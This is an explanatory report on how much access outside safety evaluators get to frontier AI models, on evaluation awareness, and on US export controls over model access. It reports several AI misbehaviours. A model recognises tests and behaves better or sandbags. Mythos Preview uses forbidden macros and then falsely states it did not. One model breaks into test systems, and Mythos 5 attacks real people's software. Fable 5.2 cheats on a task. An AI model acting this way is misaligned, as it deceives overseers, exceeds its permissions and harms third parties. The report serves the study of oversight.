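# Access to AI Models for Outside Safety Testing, and Export Controls on Sensitive Technology

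## What evaluators ask for and what export controls cover

Companies that build advanced AI models let some outsiders test them for safety, and what testers can learn depends on how much of the model the company lets them access. Governments have begun to regulate the same access as a transfer of sensitive technology. Both issues arose in June 2026 with Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. In the weeks before its launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had been trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, as had the US government and several private groups. The head of AISI's red team (the staff who attack a system to find its weak points) reported substantial progress towards a universal method for defeating the safeguards, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered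 Anthropic to suspend access to the model for every foreign national, inside the United States or out. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions no exception for foreign safety testers, such as the British officials at AISI.

### What a model is made of, and who tests it

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed design. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same when the model is used. When someone sends the model text, the computer passes it through the design layer by layer. Each layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ with every input and last only as long as the computation. The model then gives every possible next fragment of text a raw score, called a logit, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a fragment. Most recent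 models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide this text from customers or show only a summary.

Customers rarely use an AI model on its own. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model from the system around it, which adds a user interface, safety filters and connections to other software. The same model can be part of many systems with quite different risks. Their paper, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies. Google supported the project.

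An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. In a test of dangerous abilities, the evaluator tries to find out whether the model could help with large-scale harm, such as making a chemical weapon or automating a cyberattack, if it had no safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much the model would help a malicious person with a real harmful task. Behaviour tests examine whether the model tends to deceive or flatter people, game its reward or sabotage its own work. In a safeguard test, the evaluator attacks the model's protections, for instance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safety rules. These tests call for different versions of the model, because evaluators want the safeguards off when they measure dangerous abilities but need them on when they test the safeguards themselves.

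AISI does this work mostly by voluntary agreement with developers. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Washington had asked American developers to keep unreleased models from the institute but has since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which also sent the June order. Since 2025, CAISI's remit has centred on national security and includes looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems.

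Among the private evaluators, METR measures models' ability to carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on auditing, which covers the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at AVERI, calls for auditors to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. It describes four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any material deception by the company, but the paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible.

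People other than evaluators also get access to restricted models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on the June order, distinguishes government reviewers and independent evaluators from cybersecurity defenders, who use a model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. For example, a power company that scans its code with a restricted model may make its network safer without testing whether the model itself is safe.

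### Three levels of access

Evaluator access had no common scale until recently, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three levels, each combining depth of access to the model, information about it and time to do the work. An evaluator sees only the model's outputs with black-box access, some of its internals with grey-box access, and all of its internals with white-box access.

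In the table, fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of examples. It can change which requests a model refuses or bring out abilities the model already had. Gradients measure how the output would shift if each weight changed slightly. Developers use them in training, and evaluators can use them to search for inputs that make a model fail.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Time | One test this makes possible |
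|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs, the raw chain of thought, a version without refusal training, the option of switching off safety filters, basic information about training and safeguards | At least 20 business days | Put hazardous questions to the version without refusal training, to learn whether the ordinary model cannot answer them or merely declines |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Everything in AL1, plus probabilities for each output token, control over how the model picks its words, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and a description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Fine-tune the model on hazardous material and see whether a hidden ability comes out |
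| AL3 (white-box) | Everything in AL2, plus full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing, and the developer's full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Search the activations for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more than a paying customer receives. It also exceeds what evaluators have usually had, at least in length of access. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies could provide AL2 now, but AL3 is further off. As of January 2026, they report, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private), and the experiments that support deeper access mostly used models with public weights. They relied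 on published documents, so they may have missed private arrangements that went further.

The meaning of the labels has already started to shift. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 but place the raw chain of thought in AL2 and include reading and rewriting the weights in AL3. Charnock and colleagues note that white-box tests can run through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A company might agree to AL3 if it means testing through an interface but refuse if it means letting evaluators read and rewrite the weights.

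### Using a model, inspecting it and holding a copy

Much of the argument about access turns on that difference. "Access to a model" can mean three things, and they carry very different risks.

The first is use, in which a person types a prompt, or a program sends one through an application programming interface (API), and the model returns text. The weights never move, and the developer can monitor the traffic and close the account. Anthropic's response to the June order indicates how firm this control is. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and the company announced the same day that it was cutting off every customer.

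Remote white-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The evaluator sends a test, the developer runs it, and the evaluator gets back activations, gradients or the results of a calculation on them. Some arrangements also let the evaluator alter the activations or fine-tune a copy that stays on the developer's machines. The evaluator receives more information than an ordinary user does, and a hostile evaluator could learn something from it about how the developer built the model, but the developer can still end the session.

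Custody means having a copy of the model's weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power to run it can use the model in private, train it further and remove its safety training. The developer cannot see any of this or get the copy back. This loss of control matters most to a security official, and most evaluators could do the tests in the table above without custody.

But keeping the weights at home does not protect everything. A rival who can only use a model can still collect enough of its outputs to train another model that copies some of its abilities, a practice known as distillation. Developers try to detect this. For example, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* lists distillation among the things Fable 5's filters screen for, along with requests about hacking, biology and chemistry.

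### What US law counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American controls on civilian technology with military uses. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Broadly, an official or company lawyer must decide whether something is an item under the regulations, whether it has been exported, and whether that export needs a licence.

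Items are commodities, software or technology. "Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the statutory definition as information necessary for the development, production or use of a commodity, software or other technology. This definition easily covers instructions for making a turbine blade. It is harder to apply to an AI model, because one has to say what the model is necessary for. BIS did extend controls to some model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration then chose not to enforce the rule.

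Export controls do not apply to published material, meaning unclassified software or technology that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, apart from a few exceptions such as some encryption software. A model whose weights anyone can download for free is therefore ordinarily not covered. Wide use alone does not remove a model from the controls if users cannot download it, as was the case with Fable 5, which was available to hundreds of millions of people.

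Sending an item abroad, physically or electronically, is the most obvious kind of export. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and some transfers within a country. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a British engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Britain, called a deemed export, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident or has certain protected status. The definition depends on the person's nationality and residence, not on why they want the technology. An American at CAISI and a Briton at AISI could therefore run the same test on the same model, and only the Briton's access would raise the question of a licence. Evaluators with international staff could face that question within a single team. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*,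 another law firm's note, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

A licence is permission from BIS for a particular export. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and a company can normally work this out from published rules. BIS can also impose a licence requirement without a public rule, by sending one company an is-informed letter saying that a named item now needs a licence. The June order took this form. According to Mayer Brown, it relied in part on a provision for cases where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

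For years, export controls did not seem to cover people who only use a model over the internet. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and reads the bill as a sign that existing law does not give it that power. The June letter nevertheless treated API access as a controlled release.

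On the older view, a British evaluator who only sends prompts receives no export, but one who receives a copy of the weights clearly does if the weights are a controlled item. Remote inspection is harder to classify. The weights stay where they are, but activations and gradients may cross the border, and a government could argue that these are technical information about the model's internal workings. The three opinions concern access in which no technology moves, so they probably do not settle the question.

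### The Mythos and Fable models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are two forms of the same underlying model. Fable is the public form, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available to organisations that Anthropic has approved.

- **Early April 2026:** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations. The company considered it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.
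- **9 June:** Fable 5 came out, the first model of the Mythos class that the public could use, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. A small number of trusted organisations got Mythos 5.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide after the June suspension, a date given in AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.
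- **1 September:** Mythos 5.1 went to approved partners, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A public Fable 5.1 also appeared before the November release.
- **9 November:** Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when Fable 5.2's filters flag a question about hacking, the system normally passes it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model; flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. An evaluator who tried to measure hacking ability on the public version would therefore often be testing Opus 4.8. To measure the underlying model, the evaluator needs Mythos, or Fable with its filters switched off, and only Anthropic can supply either.

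## Why evaluators say that querying a model is not enough

Switching off Fable's filters gives an evaluator the right model to test, but the evaluator may still see only what the model writes. Researchers have argued since 2023 that seeing only this is not enough. At first they worried mainly about failures that a tester would never come across. By 2026 they worried more about evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is probably being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside the test.

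### The early case for deeper access

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access their work required. They listed five kinds of access: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background information such as the training data. They found that sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning, was enough for most evaluations at the time because those evaluations measured behaviour. Interpretability research, which tries to explain behaviour from a model's internal computations, needed far more access. The interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be valuable in safety evaluations but disagreed about how attainable they were. Bucknall and Trager therefore argued that evaluators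 would need access to a model's internals if these methods became reliable.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs to a language model and has to guess which ones matter. (Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which stood to gain from wider access.) Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in every 1,000 requests of some kind. A tester who makes 1,000 such requests still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 3,000 to bring that chance below 5%. These figures apply only if the tester has thought of the right kind of request. A backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears, may never come up in testing. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a model has no failures, even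 though queries can prove that one exists.

Access to a model's internals helps evaluators search for attacks, because they can follow the gradients instead of trying changes to a prompt at random. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Still, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers without access to those models' internals, who worked out a prompt on an openly available model and then tried it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that many black-box attacks are white-box attacks done indirectly. It also means that closed weights did not stop outsiders from finding those particular flaws.

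Evaluators also object that a model's answers limit what they can conclude. From outside, they cannot tell whether the model declined a request or a filter around the model blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. The model's own explanations help little, because they often do not match the computation that produced the answer.

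Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show what access to internals could add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who sees only the outputs can only collect examples and look for a pattern. Access to the model's activations would also let the auditor train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot pander to them. A capable model probably will represent them, and the auditor then has to determine whether it uses that information, which is harder.

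### How a suspected test weakens the evidence

Unlike these objections, a newer one depends on a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with AVERI, makes roughly this argument. Training makes models better at working out their circumstances, because this helps them with many tasks. Test scenarios tend to contain clues, such as an invented company or an improbably convenient chance to do wrong. A model that detects these clues may follow the rules more carefully than it would with a real customer. The evaluator would then record good behaviour and expect the same after release, when the clues are missing.

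If a model can recognise when it is being tested, passing the test can become much weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. A pass is then about five times as likely from the safe model. Now suppose the unsafe model recognises the test 90% of the time and always passes when it does. It then passes 92% of the time overall, so a pass hardly distinguishes it from the safe model. A failure is still informative because the unsafe model fails eight times as often as the safe one.

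The problem of models recognising tests is worst for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whether or not it recognises the test. But a model could also recognise a test of dangerous abilities and underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

The most direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to its task, and then edited the model's reasoning. Removing speculation about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates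 differ, presumably because speculation can only be removed from runs that contain it, and o3 already took fewer covert actions in those runs.

The two edits pushed the rate in opposite directions, so it is hard to attribute the result to the disturbance of editing itself. The written suspicion seems to have been a cause of the better behaviour. o3 still took covert actions in 13.2% of the runs where its suspicion stayed in place, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem but understated it by nearly half. The experiment covered only one model, which is now old. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators running black-box tests must assume that awareness is always present and always matters. That may be a sensible precaution, but it goes well beyond what the experiment found.

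### How often models suspect a test

Editing a model's reasoning works only on suspicions of being tested that the model writes down. Anthropic looked for unwritten ones in Mythos Preview before its limited release in April 2026. Another AI model put Mythos Preview through many scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour, and the company removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. It then took the activations from just before each reply and fed them to an activation verbaliser, which turns activations into a short English description. A grader checked the descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test.

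In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model declined, and its written reasoning treated the risk of nuclear proliferation as real. But the verbaliser's description of the activations referred to a safety evaluation with a manipulative user.

Across all the scenarios, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of awareness and 9.4% were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness: 6.5% in the activations only, 0.8% in the text only and 0.3% in both. So an evaluator who read all of the reasoning would have caught about one in seven of these turns. Anthropic ran the same analysis on about 2,700 turns of its own staff's coding work with the model and found signs of awareness in only seven. The tool evidently does not flag awareness everywhere, though routine coding is very different from a scenario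 like a uranium purchase, and dramatic real situations might trigger the tool more often.

Anthropic has also used natural language autoencoders, which pair two models. One, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which penalises descriptions that leave out too much. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic used this method and found signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of cases where the model never mentioned a test. Such readings are useful but rough. On Mythos Preview, a simpler detector that Anthropic built from the activations was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

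Later models seem more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) compares figures from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a grader with access to the model's internals judged that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its behaviour and aims, in 96% of cases.

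The figures 6.5%, 16%, 43% and 96% do not form a single series, because the first counts turns and the third counts whole transcripts, which offer many more chances for a suspicion to appear. A model that considers whether it might be in a test has also not necessarily concluded that it is. The comparison among Anthropic's recent models is sounder, as is the general upward direction. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

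### What each kind of access adds

Evaluators can miss a dangerous ability or tendency that a model has (a false negative), or they can report one it lacks or overstate one it has (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both kinds of error.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards keeps an evaluator from mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge, which is the simplest false negative. Apollo Research also wants such versions for tests of behaviour, since safety training may suppress a tendency to deceive without removing it. The evaluator needs the released version as well, because results from the version with reduced safeguards are weak evidence of how dangerous the product is, and relying on them alone could overstate the risk to the public.

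The raw chain of thought can prevent a false negative by revealing that a model failed a task deliberately, and a false positive by showing that an apparent lie was an honest mistake. But the Mythos Preview figures suggest that it may leave out most of what an evaluator would like to know about the model's suspicions.

Evaluators use fine-tuning to look for abilities that prompts do not bring out. If the model's performance on a dangerous task jumps after training on a small number of examples, the model probably had the ability already. Fine-tuning also approximates what a thief could do with stolen weights, or a customer with a fine-tuning service. With enough examples, however, the evaluator may be teaching the model something new, so the conclusion depends partly on the size and content of the training set.

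Access to the probabilities behind each word reduces statistical noise. In the earlier example, a tester needed thousands of attempts to catch an answer that appears once in 1,000. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely the model is to produce a given answer without waiting for it to appear. This works well for multiple-choice questions and short answers, but less well for long tasks, where a model can do the same harmful thing in countless ways.

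A model's activations can reveal what neither its answer nor its reasoning mentions. During training, Mythos Preview was given a task and told not to use macros, which are small automated scripts. It used them anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser, which describes activations in words, described an attempt to mislead one. That description would suggest to an evaluator that the program was dishonest rather than sloppy. However, Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning caused the false statement, and a fluent description of an activation can be wrong. Evaluators who rely on activations could easily produce false positives, so they need a second method to confirm their findings.

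Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Anthropic recorded activations on pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether an agent recognised a test, and subtracted one set from the other. This gave a direction in the activations that roughly represents awareness of a test. The researchers then suppressed that direction and repeated the audits. They did the same with two related directions, for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed. For comparison, they also used directions unrelated to testing, taken from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Without this control, they could have mistaken the general effects of changing activations for the effect of reduced awareness.

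With its awareness suppressed, an early version of Mythos Preview misbehaved somewhat more, mostly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Anthropic's two previous models did without it. These results support the argument less strongly than the o3 result does, at least for deception, the behaviour that most concerns Apollo Research. They are reassuring about that version of the model, but nobody could have learned this from the ordinary test results, and evaluators outside Anthropic could not check it.

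Mythos 5.2 shows more awareness, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Readers of the system card know that they should discount the test results, but not by how much.

Apollo Research and AVERI make three demands based on these points. Evaluators should have access, at a minimum, to the raw chain of thought, the activations, fine-tuning and versions with reduced safeguards. If a company has a way to suppress a model's awareness of being tested during its own tests, outside evaluators should have an equivalent. More generally, outsiders should have whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they do not need it or can do as well without it. The last demand is the most persuasive because it does not require anyone to prove first that a particular method works. If Anthropic thought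 steering was worth doing before it released Mythos Preview, an outsider who wants to check its conclusions has a good reason to do the same. The EU's Code of Practice already lists activations and gradients among what a developer's own evaluators should have where appropriate.

### Which tests need a copy of the weights

Everything described so far could happen on the developer's machines. The o3 experiment required researchers to edit reasoning text and have the model continue from it. The work on Mythos Preview required reading and changing activations. OpenAI was already selling remote fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in 2023. Developers can even offer API access to a base model, the version that exists before any training in how to behave, as *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out.

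Casper and colleagues list ten techniques for testing a model, from ordinary test questions to gradient-based attacks and interpretability. All ten are possible with remote white-box access, which they call de facto white-box access. Of the activities they list, only copying the parameters requires more access. This is partly true by definition, since they define de facto access as permission to do everything else. In 2024 nobody had built an interface that was flexible, comprehensive and secure, and they called designing one an open research problem. An evaluator offered a real interface may well find that it lacks a function that a new test requires.

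Custody of a model's weights would mainly spare evaluators from having to trust the developer. When tests run on the company's servers, the company may be able to watch them, learn what the evaluator looks for and train the next model accordingly. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. The evaluator also has to trust that the model it tests is the one customers will get. To check this, they suggest comparing statistical signatures of the tested and released models. A developer can also withdraw an old model, which prevents anyone from repeating the experiment, so Bucknall and Trager asked companies to keep old versions available. An evaluator with its own copy would avoid these problems, but the developer would lose control of the weights. Each problem also has a remedy that leaves the weights with the developer. Evaluators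 therefore have a strong case for remote access to a model's internals, but a much weaker one for custody.

It is less certain how much outside evaluators would gain from such access. Anthropic made all the internal measurements reported here on Mythos, its own model, and the o3 experiment was a joint project with o3's developer. Company researchers know the model's design and have tools built for it. An outside team working with the model for the first time may need weeks to get a reliable reading from its activations.

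### What outputs alone still reveal

Black-box tests also observe the behaviour that people care about, which internal measurements do not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and gives several reasons to value it. An auditor can query a system repeatedly, the same method works for models of any design, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Evaluation awareness undermines the last of these advantages, but the other two still hold, and querying carries fewer risks for the developer than deeper access does.

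Evaluators have found a good deal this way. Staff at UK AISI established from the outside that a version of Mythos Preview could complete both of their simulated network attacks (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). They also found cheating by reviewing test transcripts. In one case, AISI had set up a hacking test wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model then wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which triggered a security alert. AISI describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

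In a worse incident in July 2026, during another hacking test at AISI, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulation and studied the model's actions, its reasoning text and its answers to questions about what the test allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

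This case complicates the argument about awareness, because a model that believes nothing is real may behave worse than usual, in which case a test would overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 had been wrong about real people. It also fits the made-up numbers above, where awareness made a pass uninformative but not a failure. Black-box tests are still good at revealing problems with a model but are becoming worse at ruling them out.

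Prompts alone can measure some of the effect of awareness. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment needed no special access. But a line in a prompt can only make a model surer that it is in a test. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, its rate of cheating in real work could be higher than 34%, and no prompt would reveal by how much. To lower a model's suspicion, an evaluator has to steer the model, edit its reasoning or build a more convincing test.

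UK AISI has worked on the last of these. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulating the work of a model deployed inside an AI company. Realistic tests don't require access to a model's internals, but the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 suggests that realism is getting harder to achieve.

### Information and time

An evaluator sometimes needs information about a model more than deeper access to it. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training methods, data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. This information helps an evaluator decide where to look. If the company has already tested a model thoroughly for help with chemical weapons but hardly at all for deception, the outsider can spend the available days on deception.

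Some of the information evaluators need beyond the model's responses takes little effort for a company to provide. For one evaluation, Charnock and colleagues report, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Full internal reports and transcripts would help more. Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was concerned that this might be because the model recognised it was being tested. Transcripts of Anthropic's own tests could have helped Apollo judge whether that was the case.

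Evaluators also need enough time to use the access they are given. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks mostly run existing tests and find the more obvious problems. They rarely have time to design a new test for an unfamiliar model or to repeat one that went wrong. Fine-tuning and interpretability work take longer than prompting, so five days of access to a model's activations is less useful than it sounds. Longer access has a drawback too, because the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the evaluator studied.

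Brundage and colleagues add that even complete access to one model can mislead. A company usually runs many versions, some for internal use and some with weaker guardrails for particular customers, and an audit of the best-known one may miss the riskiest. A small change to the filters or tools after the audit can also make its findings out of date. The lowest of their four levels of assurance, a few weeks of testing through an API, can let auditors say that they found no evidence of a particular ability. It cannot detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, or deliberate concealment by the company. At the next level, which takes months, auditors get partial access to internals, interview staff, read decision records and repeat some of the company's own tests to check whether it ran them as described. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the first level costs very roughly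 $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same public access as any customer, far below either level. Only a few got a model early or on special terms. For most evaluators, getting a version without refusal training and a month to work with it would be a bigger improvement than seeing the model's activations.

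## What evaluator access can expose, and how it can be limited

A model without refusal training helps an evaluator because it answers hazardous questions, and a criminal would want it for the same reason. Activations and training records can help explain a model's behaviour, but they could also help a rival build a similar model. Developers cite these dangers as a reason to restrict evaluators' access, though until 2026 there was no widely accepted account of which kind of access creates which danger. Hurel and colleagues tried to provide one in a RUSI report published in May.

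### The RUSI taskforce's map of risks

Hurel and colleagues ran three online workshops between October and December 2025. Including separate consultations, 39 experts took part, and some reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project and is one of the companies that decide how much access evaluators get. Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions, so their report does not read as a case for secrecy, but developers' staff helped judge which risks are serious. The report covers only closed models, and only access by private evaluators and independent researchers. It excludes access by government regulators, so it is unclear how far its ratings apply to a government body such as AISI.

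Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of risk. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, a practice American companies have accused Chinese companies of. In capability reconstruction, an adversary gets no copy but learns enough about the training methods and data to build something similar. Model manipulation means altering the model, for instance by planting a backdoor, which affects everyone who uses it afterwards. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged and wears off when the session ends. The remaining categories are familiar from ordinary computer security: accidental exposure of sensitive information, credential compromise (someone steals an evaluator's login) and access persistence (someone exploits access that outlasts the authorised period). They add weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the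 others.

Some of the threats in these categories are hypothetical, as Hurel and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the real examples did not involve safety testing. For reconstruction, they cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing details of the company's AI data centres. For credential compromise, they cite attackers who stole login tokens from a sales chatbot and used them to extract customers' data. In another case, a contractor working for Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to anyone on the internet. The case closest to evaluation is Meta's LLaMA, described below.

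The report's central matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a main mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks a combination that Hurel and colleagues consider not applicable. They call the ratings severity levels, but the ratings do not measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

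| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
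| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and networks | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

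Permission to change a model's internals has the most high risk ratings, four, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest access overall. They consider prompting and test results the least risky, but configuration looks even safer by a simple count because it has no high ratings. Prompting gets a high rating for jailbreaks, which is to be expected because finding jailbreaks is often the purpose of the test.

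Two of the high ratings do not apply to every form of access. The row for reading internals covers everything from a few selected activations to the complete weights. Its high rating for theft reflects the risk that someone copies the weights directly, which an evaluator who receives only activations through an interface cannot do. A developer who cited that rating to refuse remote white-box access would be misusing it. The high rating for manipulation assumes that the evaluator's changes could reach other users. They cannot if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's machines and the developer deletes it afterwards. The report's table of remedies has no entry for manipulation, although it recommends isolated fine-tuning as a defence against jailbreaks.

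### Leaks of a model

In February 2023, Meta distributed LLaMA, a language model it was still developing, to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to a combination of human error, technical error and inadequate protection. Meta had no technical means of controlling the copies it had given out. When a developer distributes copies this way, one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to make a model permanently public.

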